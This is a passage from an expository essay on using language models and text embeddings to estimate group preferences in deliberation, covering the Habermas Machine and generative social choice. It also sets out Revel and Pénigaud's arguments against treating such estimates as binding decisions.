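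It isn't clear how much the more elaborate methods improve the final text. In the first study of generative social choice, on which PROSE builds, participants also rated statements that a language model had written without the full procedure. Revel and Pénigaud note that participants liked these about as much as the procedure's statements. The procedure is meant to give every group a statement that represents it, which average ratings don't measure, but the comparison suggests that a language model that writes well can make up for a crude estimate of preferences.

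The Habermas Machine uses both predicted rankings and people's actual rankings. As Chooi and colleagues describe it, a language model writes 16 statements, a second model predicts how each group member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. The program does this four times, and the group members then rank the four winners, so each person has to read only four of the 64 statements. A wrong prediction can keep a good statement off the shortlist, but the members' own rankings decide which of the four is chosen.

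### Should an estimate ever decide?

Revel and Pénigaud argue that nobody should use such estimates to make binding decisions, and most of their argument doesn't depend on how accurate the estimates are.

They begin from the claim that a community has no pre-existing collective will to measure. People's preferences depend partly on how a question reaches them and on whether they have had to think about it, and different fair procedures can give different results. An estimate can still help a community see where it might go, but it becomes dangerous when officials treat it as a fact that settles what the community wants.

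Their first objection to binding use is that people can't give informed consent to a rule they don't understand. People accept losing a vote partly because they can see that everyone's ballot counted equally, and they can't see this when a model turns paragraphs into utilities. The objection applies to embeddings as well as to language models, because even though anyone can check the sum of a list of distances, nobody can explain to a participant why the encoder put their text where it did.

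Revel and Pénigaud also object that a model can't be held accountable for its decisions. Citizens can demand reasons from a minister or a judge and hold them to what they said before, but a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any result. If a council adopted the result and took responsibility for it, the decision would be the council's and the estimate would only have advised it, a use that Revel and Pénigaud accept.

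Their last objection concerns a system that does know best. In a democracy, people conditionally authorise others to decide for them, and can withdraw that authority. If people believe a machine's judgment is better than their own, nobody is in a position to challenge it, and they defer to it unconditionally. They would also lose their standing as citizens, whose claims count because they are the ones making them.

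Someone who values voting only because it tends to give people what they want may not find this persuasive. To them, a sufficiently accurate estimate would be better than an election with low turnout. The disagreement is about whether legitimacy comes from getting preferences right or from the act of choosing, and no accuracy figure can settle it. For now, both views imply that distance shouldn't replace voting. Even with votes on the topic, the projected embedding gets more than one in five pairs wrong, and nobody has shown that its errors fall evenly on both sides. Blair and colleagues advise against basing binding decisions on their embeddings, citing Revel and Pénigaud.

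A final vote doesn't completely remove the problem, because people can only vote for what is on the shortlist. If an encoder misplaces every statement that a minority would have supported, the minority will have to choose among options that suit other people. An organiser could check for this by adding a few randomly chosen statements to the shortlist. If participants regularly supported these as much as the statements the program selected, the distances would be contributing little to the choice.
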